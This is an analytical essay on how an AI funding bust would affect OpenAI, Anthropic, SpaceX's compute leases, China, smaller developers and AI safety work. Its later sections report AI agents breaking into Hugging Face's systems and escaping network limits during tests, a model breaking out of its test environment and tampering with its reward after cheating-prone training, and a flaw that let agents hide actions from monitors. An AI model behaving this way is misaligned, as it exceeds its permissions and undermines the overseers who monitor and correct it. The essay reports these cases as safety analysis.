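OpenAI had more than $130 billion on its balance sheet at the end of September, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026) reports that the company expects to burn $45 billion of cash in 2026 and another $40 billion in 2027. If OpenAI can spend all $130 billion, the money would last more than three years at the 2027 rate.

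The forecast for 2027 assumes that revenue triples to $105 billion. If growth were steady, OpenAI would need to end the year with annualized revenue of about $190 billion, up from the $50 billion where it stalled in the autumn. If revenue stayed at $50 billion and costs followed the plan, OpenAI would use up $95 billion of cash in the year and run out in about 16 months. Its actual costs would be somewhat lower than planned because it would have fewer user queries to answer.

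OpenAI is finding it harder to raise money. In September, it wanted $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. By December, it was seeking up to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion and had extended the deadline for investors, according to Exame's *OpenAI enfrenta resistência para captar US$ 20 bilhões* (2026). An adviser to wealthy investors told the Financial Times that none of his clients were interested, which had never happened to him before with an AI lab (relayed in 金融界's *万亿美元估值遭质疑！OpenAI选择推迟上市，并缩减融资规模*, 2026). Even the full $20 billion would pay for only half of OpenAI's planned cash use in 2027.

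OpenAI has also moved its own share sale from 2026 to the first half of 2027. It plans to borrow, but no major agency has rated its debt, which makes loans expensive. 世界新聞網's *傳OpenAI募資受阻 IPO延至明年上半年* reports that an investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic called OpenAI the biggest loser from Anthropic's share sale. The two sales compete for some of the same investors, and anyone who wants to own part of an AI lab can now buy Anthropic's shares on the stock exchange.

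OpenAI has committed to spend around $750 billion on compute by the end of the decade. Spread evenly over 2027 to 2030, that would be about $188 billion a year, almost four times its current annualized revenue. Outsiders cannot tell how much of this OpenAI could cancel, because its prospectus is still confidential. OpenAI's suppliers would have reasons to compromise. Nearly half of OpenAI's $34 billion of costs in 2025 went to Microsoft, according to leaked accounts cited in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Microsoft also owns a large stake in OpenAI, so it could lose both a customer and an investment if it insisted on full payment.

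OpenAI therefore has enough money to survive a short funding freeze, but it could not meet its commitments through a long one unless its revenue grew several-fold. Without that growth, it would have to give up leases on chips, and the chips' owners would look for another customer.

### SpaceX and the clusters it built for Grok

Compute has already moved from a weaker developer, xAI, to a stronger one, Anthropic, without a bankruptcy. Elon Musk's xAI built the Colossus data centers in Memphis to train its Grok models, and SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026. In the first quarter, SpaceX's AI business had $818 million of revenue and an operating loss of $2.5 billion, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Mocks Anthropic With Chilling AI Warning*. Anthropic had about $4.7 billion of revenue in the same quarter and was short of chips.

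In May, SpaceX agreed to lease Anthropic about 325,000 Nvidia chips across Colossus 1 and Colossus 2 for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029. IT之家's *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除* (2026) reports that SpaceX's prospectus described the deal as a way to make money from unused compute. At the full rate, three months' rent is $3.75 billion, more than four times what SpaceX's whole AI business took in during the first quarter.

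The companies expanded the lease several times. Anthropic's payments are due to reach about $3.1 billion a month in December 2026, when it expects to have all the capacity. They could total $120.5 billion by 2029. Google pays another $920 million a month. Together, the leases would bring SpaceX about $48 billion a year.

Anthropic alone provided 34.5% of SpaceX's third-quarter revenue, according to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* (2026). Udinmwen (2026) reports in *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* that SpaceX now earns more than half its money from renting out AI compute. Musk has warned his engineers that they could lose their jobs for wasting chips, and he has given less priority to Grok Imagine, SpaceX's image and video generator.

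The original agreement ran for three months, after which ending it required 90 days' notice. Musk called it a 180-day lease and said SpaceX wanted to be able to take the chips back if it needed them. Under the current agreements, either company can give notice once the initial periods end in January and March 2027, so the leases could end between April and June. Google can also leave on 90 days' notice from 2027, according to Kowalski's *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute* (2026).

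Accounts of what Anthropic will do conflict:

- An account on X posted a summary of a meeting with analysts at which Anthropic executives supposedly said the lease would not continue past the middle of 2027. Neither company has confirmed it, according to Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026).
- SemiAnalysis told clients that Anthropic might not renew about 50,000 H200s.
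- Musk says Anthropic told him it would very likely stay and wants to rent much more, and that Google wants more too, IT之家 reports.

The last two can both be true. The H200s are at most about 15% of the chips in the original lease, so Anthropic could drop them and rent newer ones. It also has good reason to leave eventually, since $3.1 billion a month is 46% of its revenue at the October run rate. By mid-November, nobody had reported a notice to cancel.

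The exit clause could also help SpaceX. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya argues that if data centers become scarce, SpaceX could end the lease and re-lease the capacity at two or three times the price. Musk replied that the clause works both ways, because SpaceX would earn less if compute became plentiful, according to IT之家's *马斯克回应SpaceX与Anthropic算力协议* (2026). In a bust, Anthropic could threaten to leave to get the market rent. It couldn't do the same with Google or Amazon, whose contracts it mostly cannot cancel.

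SpaceX would then be the company at risk. It has agreed to a $40 billion deal with the investment firm Apollo to lease chips and servers, and plans to spend $390 billion on compute in 2027. It could lose both tenants within months of signing for that hardware.

The transfer is also incomplete. SpaceX was still training Grok-5 at Colossus 2 and said it had enough capacity for its own models. It also leased out its chips during a shortage, when using them itself meant giving up a lot of rent. A run the size of Grok 4's uses chips that could otherwise be rented out for $950 million at October's H100 rent, but only $400 million if rents fell as they did in China. In a bust, a weaker developer with its own data center would therefore give up less rent by training, and could keep training as long as it could pay its lenders. A developer that rents its chips would have to stop once it ran out of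 money.

### Governments and state funds

The United States could keep a lab going with loans, guarantees or contracts. In November 2025, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that a federal guarantee could make it cheaper to borrow for data centers. After criticism, she said OpenAI was not asking for one, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centers. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, ruled out a federal bailout, arguing that if one of the country's frontier companies failed, others would take its place.

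Those statements came almost a year before the sell-off, when refusing help was easy. A government facing bank losses or worried about China might decide to help. In 2008 and 2009, American administrations committed about $80 billion to carmakers and their finance arms. The same sum would cover two years of OpenAI's planned cash use, but less than half a year of its compute commitments if these are spread evenly over time.

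Sacks's argument is strongest if the aim is to keep some American company at the frontier, since Google and the other hyperscalers would probably survive. It is weaker if the aim is to keep several competing labs or to protect lenders. The form of a rescue would also matter, because guaranteeing a neocloud's loans would keep its chips running without paying anyone to train a model on them, while buying AI services from a lab in advance would give it money for research.

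Chatham House's *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025) predicts that struggling American labs will look for more defense work. In 2025 the Pentagon gave Google, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. OpenAI expects to use up $200 million in cash about every two days in 2027, so military contracts would have to be many times larger to replace investors' money.

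Gulf states have more freedom to invest at a loss. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, and other Emirati investors expect to join OpenAI's funding round, according to 金融界's summary of the Financial Times report. Their money comes largely from oil, so an AI bust would not directly cut it off. They may want something besides a return, such as data centers at home. But the chips in those data centers need American export licenses, so the US government has some say over where a Gulf-funded lab could train.

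### What a bust would do for China

Chatham House argues that China would gain in the long run. American labs short of money would raise prices and concentrate on wealthy customers and government contracts. Chinese developers rely on state investment, subsidies and private capital, and they favor smaller, cheaper models that anyone can download. They could win customers in developing countries, who would find it expensive to switch back after building Chinese models into their infrastructure.

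Later evidence weakens part of this argument. Chatham House wrote in December 2025 that language models were reaching a plateau, but IBTimes UK reports a later METR assessment that Anthropic's models had improved on benchmark tasks about 1.9 times faster since October 2025, though with substantial uncertainty. The argument still holds for a bust caused by low profits, since labs would then need to charge more however good their models were. Falling rents would weaken it, because American companies could also serve users more cheaply.

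Chinese companies could sell more models abroad without being able to train the best one. If they kept just over 5% of the world's AI compute through 2026, they had about 2 million H100-equivalents running at the end of the year. In 100 days, half of that compute could do about seven times the computation used to train Grok 4, but several competing companies own the chips, which include different makes that do not work together easily. Even if China doubled its stock while the rest of the world added no chips, it would have less than 10% of the total.

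American export controls would keep most of the cheap hardware out of China. A bankrupt neocloud could sell its chips to Google but would need a license to sell the most advanced ones to a Chinese company. The new rules on Southeast Asian data centers also make it harder for Chinese companies to rent chips. Chinese developers would therefore benefit less than American developers from falling rents.

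Chatham House expects Washington to consider tighter export controls after a bust but doubts how well they would work, because of smuggling and because many chips have both civilian and military uses. Controls also encourage China to develop its own chips. A bust could make smuggling more tempting, since many owners would badly need to sell their chips. Nvidia would also have more reason to lobby for permission to sell to China. Washington could also loosen the controls. In December 2025, President Trump announced that he would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to approved Chinese customers.

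### What smaller developers could afford

The table gives the cost of the final training run alone, assuming H100s run at 40% of their peak speed. Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest model in 2024, took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. The last row shows a run one-thousandth the size of Grok 4's.

| Final training run | At $2.74 an hour | At $1.14 an hour | At $0.62 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier trend at the end of 2026 (5 × 10²⁷ FLOP) | $9.5 billion | $4.0 billion | $2.2 billion |
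| Grok 4, 2025 (5 × 10²⁶ FLOP) | $950 million | $400 million | $215 million |
| Llama 3.1 405B, 2024 (3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP) | $72 million | $30 million | $16 million |
| A thousandth of Grok 4 (5 × 10²³ FLOP) | $950,000 | $400,000 | $215,000 |

Universities could not pay for a frontier run at any of these rents. A research group with a large grant could afford the smallest run, and a national program could afford one the size of Llama's. Most university research needs much less compute, because people can test training methods on small models and study large ones that others have released. Cheap compute might also encourage researchers to try designs other than the transformer, since labs under pressure to release products have less time to do so. But a design that works in a small model may fail in a large one, and few universities could pay for the larger test.

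Start-ups that release open-weight models would gain more. Better algorithms also cut their costs about 3.5-fold a year, according to the estimate Whitfill and colleagues use. A developer trying to match Grok 4 a year after its release would need about $270 million of compute at October's rent, or about $115 million if rents fell as far as they did in China. The true cost could be well above or below these estimates.

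Followers can also run fewer experiments by copying what worked. Some train on a stronger model's answers, which lets them learn from it without repeating its developer's research. Anthropic estimates that 5–7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who broke its terms of service, and Mint thinks these customers probably include other labs training on its models' answers.

Reflection AI, an American start-up that develops open-weight models, rents compute from SpaceX with an exit clause similar to Anthropic's. If rents fell, it could ask for a lower price or leave. But it would still need money from investors, and a bust that made its compute cheap would also make them more cautious. Open-weight developers have a further problem, because other companies can run their models without paying them.

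### Fewer developers at the frontier, more behind it

A bust would probably leave fewer companies able to train the most capable models. Anthropic says in its prospectus that its competitors for compute include companies with "significantly greater financial resources than us" (quoted in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, 2026). Those companies would also be the most likely buyers of bankrupt owners' best clusters, which may stay expensive even if smaller ones get cheap.

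A short funding freeze might not force anyone out of frontier training, since Anthropic and OpenAI both have large reserves. If the freeze lasted three years and revenue stayed flat, OpenAI would probably drop out or need a rescuer, while Anthropic could still be training. If revenue instead fell by half for those three years, Anthropic would also need a rescuer. Google and Amazon would be obvious candidates because each is already an Anthropic investor and supplier. Frontier training could then be left almost entirely to companies with profits from other businesses, plus any lab that a government chose to support.

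Models a year or two behind would spread more widely. At $1.14 an hour, the compute for a run the size of Grok 4's costs about two days of Anthropic's revenue, and a run the size of Llama's costs less than a tenth of that. Many companies and governments could pay for one or the other. But smaller developers get many of their methods and some of their training data from the leaders. If the remaining leaders cut research and published less, the smaller developers would catch up for a while and then have to pay for more of their own experiments.

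## What a bust would change in the case for catastrophic risk

Some researchers, including people at the frontier labs, think AI could kill most people or permanently take control away from them. One common version of the argument depends on compute continuing to grow:

- Developers keep adding compute and improving their methods, so their models become more capable.
- Within some years, this produces systems that can defeat human attempts to correct them or shut them down.
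- Nobody yet knows how to make such systems reliably safe, and nobody is likely to find out in time.
- Competition leads someone to build them anyway.

Incidents in 2026 gave some support to the claim that safety knowledge is missing. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed three cases in which its models had gained unauthorized access to real computers during tests. Anthropic later wrote that its checks before release had not revealed misalignment (a gap between what developers want a system to do and what it tries to do) that severe. None of these models came close to overpowering anyone, but their developers had failed to predict how they would behave.

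### A delay or a dead end

A bust would weaken the claim that compute will keep growing. If low profits cause the bust, more capable systems remain possible, and the bust affects only when they arrive. If the cause is that models have stopped improving despite more compute, such systems may not arrive at all without new ideas. The evidence for this would be the models' failure to improve, and the fall in spending would add little to it.

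*The future of alignment if LLMs are a bubble*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that if language models were a quick path to AGI (AI that matches people at most intellectual work), the industry would certainly not be in a bubble. By that reasoning, a bubble would mean that language models are not a quick path to AGI. But the post also grants that a transformative technology can fail to make its developers a profit, so a bubble is weak evidence about where the technology leads. A lab could also run out of money a year or two before its models became valuable enough to pay for themselves.

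A commenter on the post estimated that, for progress to continue, at least one company would need 2–4 gigawatts of compute for training by 2030 and as much again for inference. By the same estimate, yearly revenue of $40–80 billion should cover this. Anthropic's revenue already runs at about $68 billion a year. The commenter thought a burst bubble might reduce the training compute used for the best models of 2031 by up to a factor of three. That is about eight months of growth if training compute grows fivefold a year, or 19 months if it only doubles each year.

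### What extra time would be worth

The LessWrong post describes extra time to prepare as the biggest benefit of a bubble. Transformer also expects a crash to delay AGI, because almost no published forecasts allow for a fall in investment. Todd has written that a 50% fall in AI share prices might add a couple of years to his estimate of when transformative AI will arrive.

Extra years help only if people keep doing safety research. Suppose dangerous systems would otherwise arrive in *T* years, a bust delays them by *D* years, and safety research continues at a fraction *s* of its former rate. More research gets done before they arrive only if:

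*s × (T + D) > T*

If *T* is four years and *D* is two, *s* has to be above two-thirds. Halving safety research for all six years would produce three years' worth of work at the old rate, compared with four without a bust. If research fell by half for only two years and then recovered, the total would be five years' worth. A short funding gap therefore still allows a net gain, but a long one could cancel it.

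The formula counts every year of research equally, although later years may be worth more because researchers can study more advanced models. For example, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an experiment in which the company deliberately trained a large model on 80 flawed tasks that the model could pass by cheating. In simulations, the model then broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward. It had not misbehaved to the same degree before that training. An experiment like this needs a capable model and a lot of compute, so falling compute rents would help researchers outside the labs if someone still paid their salaries.

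### Whether developers would race less

Developers hurry partly because they expect competitors to go ahead without them. Anthropic once promised to pause training if its models' capabilities outran its ability to control them. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company withdrew that promise in February 2026, citing what would happen if only one developer paused.

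A bust could leave fewer labs at the frontier, and a handful of companies could agree to slow down more easily than a dozen. But even two or three rich companies can race each other, and the survivors might become stronger. The commenter who estimated the cost of progress expects a company such as Google to be able to choose from failed rivals' researchers and nearly finished data centers.

They could also keep racing China. Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *When it all comes crashing down* quotes Lizzi Lee, a specialist in the Chinese economy, who considers China less exposed to a bust because it concentrates on using AI in manufacturing, logistics and public services. An index of Chinese technology shares did fall 40% in less than four months, according to a Reuters report cited in Common Dreams' *Will the AI Bubble Burst in the Face of the Working Class?* But Lee's argument is about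 policy and investment, so the fall doesn't refute it.

If she is right, American officials might resist any slowdown for fear that China would catch up. That fear could persist even after the evidence for it has weakened, since a country that cares more about using AI in factories than about building the most capable model is a less dangerous rival in a race to build one.

### An opening for regulation

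In *We're not prepared for an AI market crash*, Remmelt (2025) argues that campaigners should treat a crash as their best chance to restrict the labs. He expects executives short of money to struggle against organized opposition, while journalists turn on companies they used to praise. In *If AI is in a bubble and the bubble bursts*, a 2024 forum discussion, a commenter called huw had similarly proposed using a lull in lobbying to secure controls on large models, enforcement before harm occurs, and international treaties. Remmelt suggested in reply that developers should need approval before selling a model, and that independent auditors should check the safety tests.

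Crashes have led to laws before. The historian Margaret O'Mara told Transformer that the rules Franklin Roosevelt introduced after the Great Depression may have contributed to decades of American growth. But many of those rules dealt with banks and stock sales, because banks and the stock market had failed. After a crash in data center debt, legislators would have a more obvious reason to regulate lending and accounting than to regulate the training of dangerous models.

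Knight Lee, a commenter on Remmelt's post, doubts that a crash would change how policymakers see AI. He expects other companies to absorb the failed labs, people to keep using the models, and most of the outrage to come from investors who are used to losses. Remmelt answered that artists, privacy campaigners, some Christians and other groups are already angry about AI. But these groups are angry about different things, and Remmelt concedes that people worried about catastrophic risk have little experience building coalitions of such groups.

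A recession would also compete with catastrophic risk for politicians' attention. Krugman argues in *After the Bubble Bursts* that a burst AI bubble would almost surely cause a recession, and that unemployment would stay high for several years. Governments trying to save jobs might be reluctant to put new burdens on a struggling industry. If companies used the recession to replace workers with AI, the pressure to regulate AI could grow, but mainly to protect jobs.

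Remmelt's case also assumes that the labs are close to failing. When he wrote, OpenAI and Anthropic were each losing more than $5 billion a year and had much smaller reserves than they have now. After its share sale, Anthropic had enough money to keep paying lobbyists through a funding freeze of several years.

### Safety work at a company short of money

Labs can cut safety research at short notice, and it brings in no revenue directly. OpenAI estimates in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that monitoring its models for dangerous behavior adds roughly 20% to the compute used for the inference it monitors. At that rate, a lab that spends $1 billion on monitored inference could save about $200 million by switching the monitors off.

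Staff are another large cost. In spring 2026, Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. Anthropic could afford this because it had plenty of money and more demand than it could serve, but a company that was losing customers would have far more reason to keep those engineers on features that might win them back. Labs also cut safety work during the boom, however. Remmelt notes that OpenAI closed its superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems smarter than people.

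A lack of money could also push a lab to release a model before it had finished testing it. OpenAI says its stricter security came at "great cost" and delayed its research. In August it delayed parts of the development and release of Astra, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. By December, OpenAI was behind its revenue targets, so another delay of the same length would have been harder to accept.

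Remmelt expects the opposite after a crash: investors and managers would stop pressing for product releases, and researchers would be free to follow their curiosity. That could happen at a company that no longer depended on AI sales, but a lab with fixed compute bills would need revenue even more than before. Remmelt is still worried by the prospect, because researchers with cheap chips and free time might invent designs that need much less compute and data.

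### Donors who hold AI shares

Much safety research outside the labs depends on donations, and some of the donors hold AI shares. Todd believes that Good Ventures, a large funder of AI safety work, still has old investments in Meta, and notes that other donors have stakes in Anthropic. He thinks a crash could halve donors' capital, because other shares and cryptocurrencies would probably fall too. He expects the resulting funding squeeze to be smaller than the one in 2023, which followed a crash in cryptocurrencies.

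Such losses became visible in the autumn of 2026. According to Krugman, hyperscaler shares in November were 27% below their peak. Anthropic shares worth $1 billion at their first-day high were worth about $640 million at their low on November 25. They had recovered most of that loss by December 1, and donors who invested years earlier probably still had large gains.

The price could easily fall again even if sales did not. The Korea Times' *Anthropic's post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (2026) valued the company at about 40 times its sales over the previous year, so its price depends mostly on growth that has not happened yet. If investors were willing to pay only 20 times sales, sales would have to double to keep the donors' wealth the same.

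Some donors hold AI shares so that they will have more money if AI advances faster than expected, which is when they think safety work matters most. This strategy, called mission hedging, works as long as share prices and the danger from AI rise and fall together. If models stop improving, both fall. But if low profits cause the bust, donors lose money while models continue to improve, and the hedge fails.

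Selling the shares could also mean giving up large gains. Todd considers a future in which AI companies grow from 5% of a share index to more than 50%. Their shares would then have outperformed the index at least tenfold, so a donor who had held the whole index would have missed 90% or more of the possible return. Readers objected that donors who profit from AI labs have a conflict of interest, a concern Todd shares. One of them suggested investments that rise when AI shares fall, which would give safety groups money to spend just after a crash.

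### Discredited warnings about models still in use

Todd, Remmelt and the LessWrong post on alignment all predict that a crash would hurt the reputation of people who warned about powerful AI. According to the post, OpenAI has used the risk of AGI to excite investors, so after a crash people would dismiss talk of that risk as hype. Journalists would lose interest, many funders would leave, and talented young people would choose other careers.

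Some commentators were dismissing the warnings before the sell-off began. In *Time is running out for the AI house of cards*, Howell (2026) saw desperation in recent warnings, including Amodei's September 2026 essay on the dangers of AI. He conceded that companies planning to list their shares at valuations above a trillion dollars would not normally disparage their own product. That concession weakens his case, because frightening investors would usually make it harder to raise money.

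The LessWrong author advises people in the field to point to harm that AI systems are already doing. By October 2026, they could also point to unauthorized activity by OpenAI's agents, which the company had reported to over 100 organizations, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A fall in share prices would not make those incidents less real, but fewer people might want to hear about them.

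Existing models would stay in use after a bust. Planet Money's *What if an AI bubble bursts — and that accelerates AI job losses?* (2026) describes research suggesting that businesses often replace workers with new technology during recessions, so use of AI could grow. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra can, with the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The safety organizations METR and Redwood Research found a weakness in OpenAI's internal systems that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the company's monitors. A bust that stopped training would leave both dangers in place, because neither depends on a larger training run.

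### The safety pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work in 2026 because they considered it unsafe. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and held back its largest planned run until August 28. Fortune (2026) reported that smaller training runs and customer products continued. In September, a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models, this time for 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

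Anthropic had already frozen changes to its reinforcement learning tasks for about a month in April. It found problems in over 10% of the tasks and fixed those before using them again. In the summer, it stopped its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks, along with outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models.

| | Pauses for safety in 2026 | A financial stop |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The company's leaders | Lenders, investors and customers |
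| What stops | The training and tests that the company considers most dangerous | Whatever saves the most cash soonest, often experiments |
| What ends it | The company judges its new safeguards good enough | Investors or revenue return |
| What people learn about safety | How some failures happened and how to prevent them | Nothing, unless someone keeps paying for the research |

The companies did learn from their pauses. OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their test environments, and the agents found previously unknown software flaws. OpenAI also reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, tried to attack forbidden targets in 56% of tests modeled on the Hugging Face incident, while Astra never did. OpenAI ran these tests itself, in simulation, so they are limited evidence about how Astra behaves in use.

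These pauses are also weak because the companies decide for themselves when to resume. OpenAI restarted its largest run in August because it judged its new safeguards sufficient, and another model got past its network restrictions the next month. When METR and Redwood described the weaknesses they had found, OpenAI said it had fixed all those affecting its production safeguards, but the two organizations had not checked the fixes.

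Anthropic says that slowing the whole field, unlike slowing down within one company, requires coordination between governments and industry. A bust could slow many companies at once without any agreement. But it would most affect companies that depend on investors, however careful they were, while a reckless company with profits from other businesses could carry on. Nobody could extend the slowdown if the danger remained when funding recovered.

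### When the money comes back

Cheap hardware could quickly make up for part of the delay. Suppose a lab trains no new models for two years while methods across the field improve 3.5-fold, as in the earlier estimate for frozen compute, and compute rents fall 58%, as they did in China. The lab's old budget would then rent 2.4 times as much compute, and each unit would do 3.5 times as much, so its next training run would have about eight times the effective compute of its last one.

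By the earlier estimate of how time horizon responds to compute, the new model could do tasks about 2.6 times as long. That is much less than the elevenfold gain two years of uninterrupted growth would have brought, but it would arrive in a single step, without the intermediate models that researchers could otherwise have studied. If investors also returned and paid for a run ten times larger, the new model could do tasks about 7.5 times as long, and developers would recover most of the lost progress within months.
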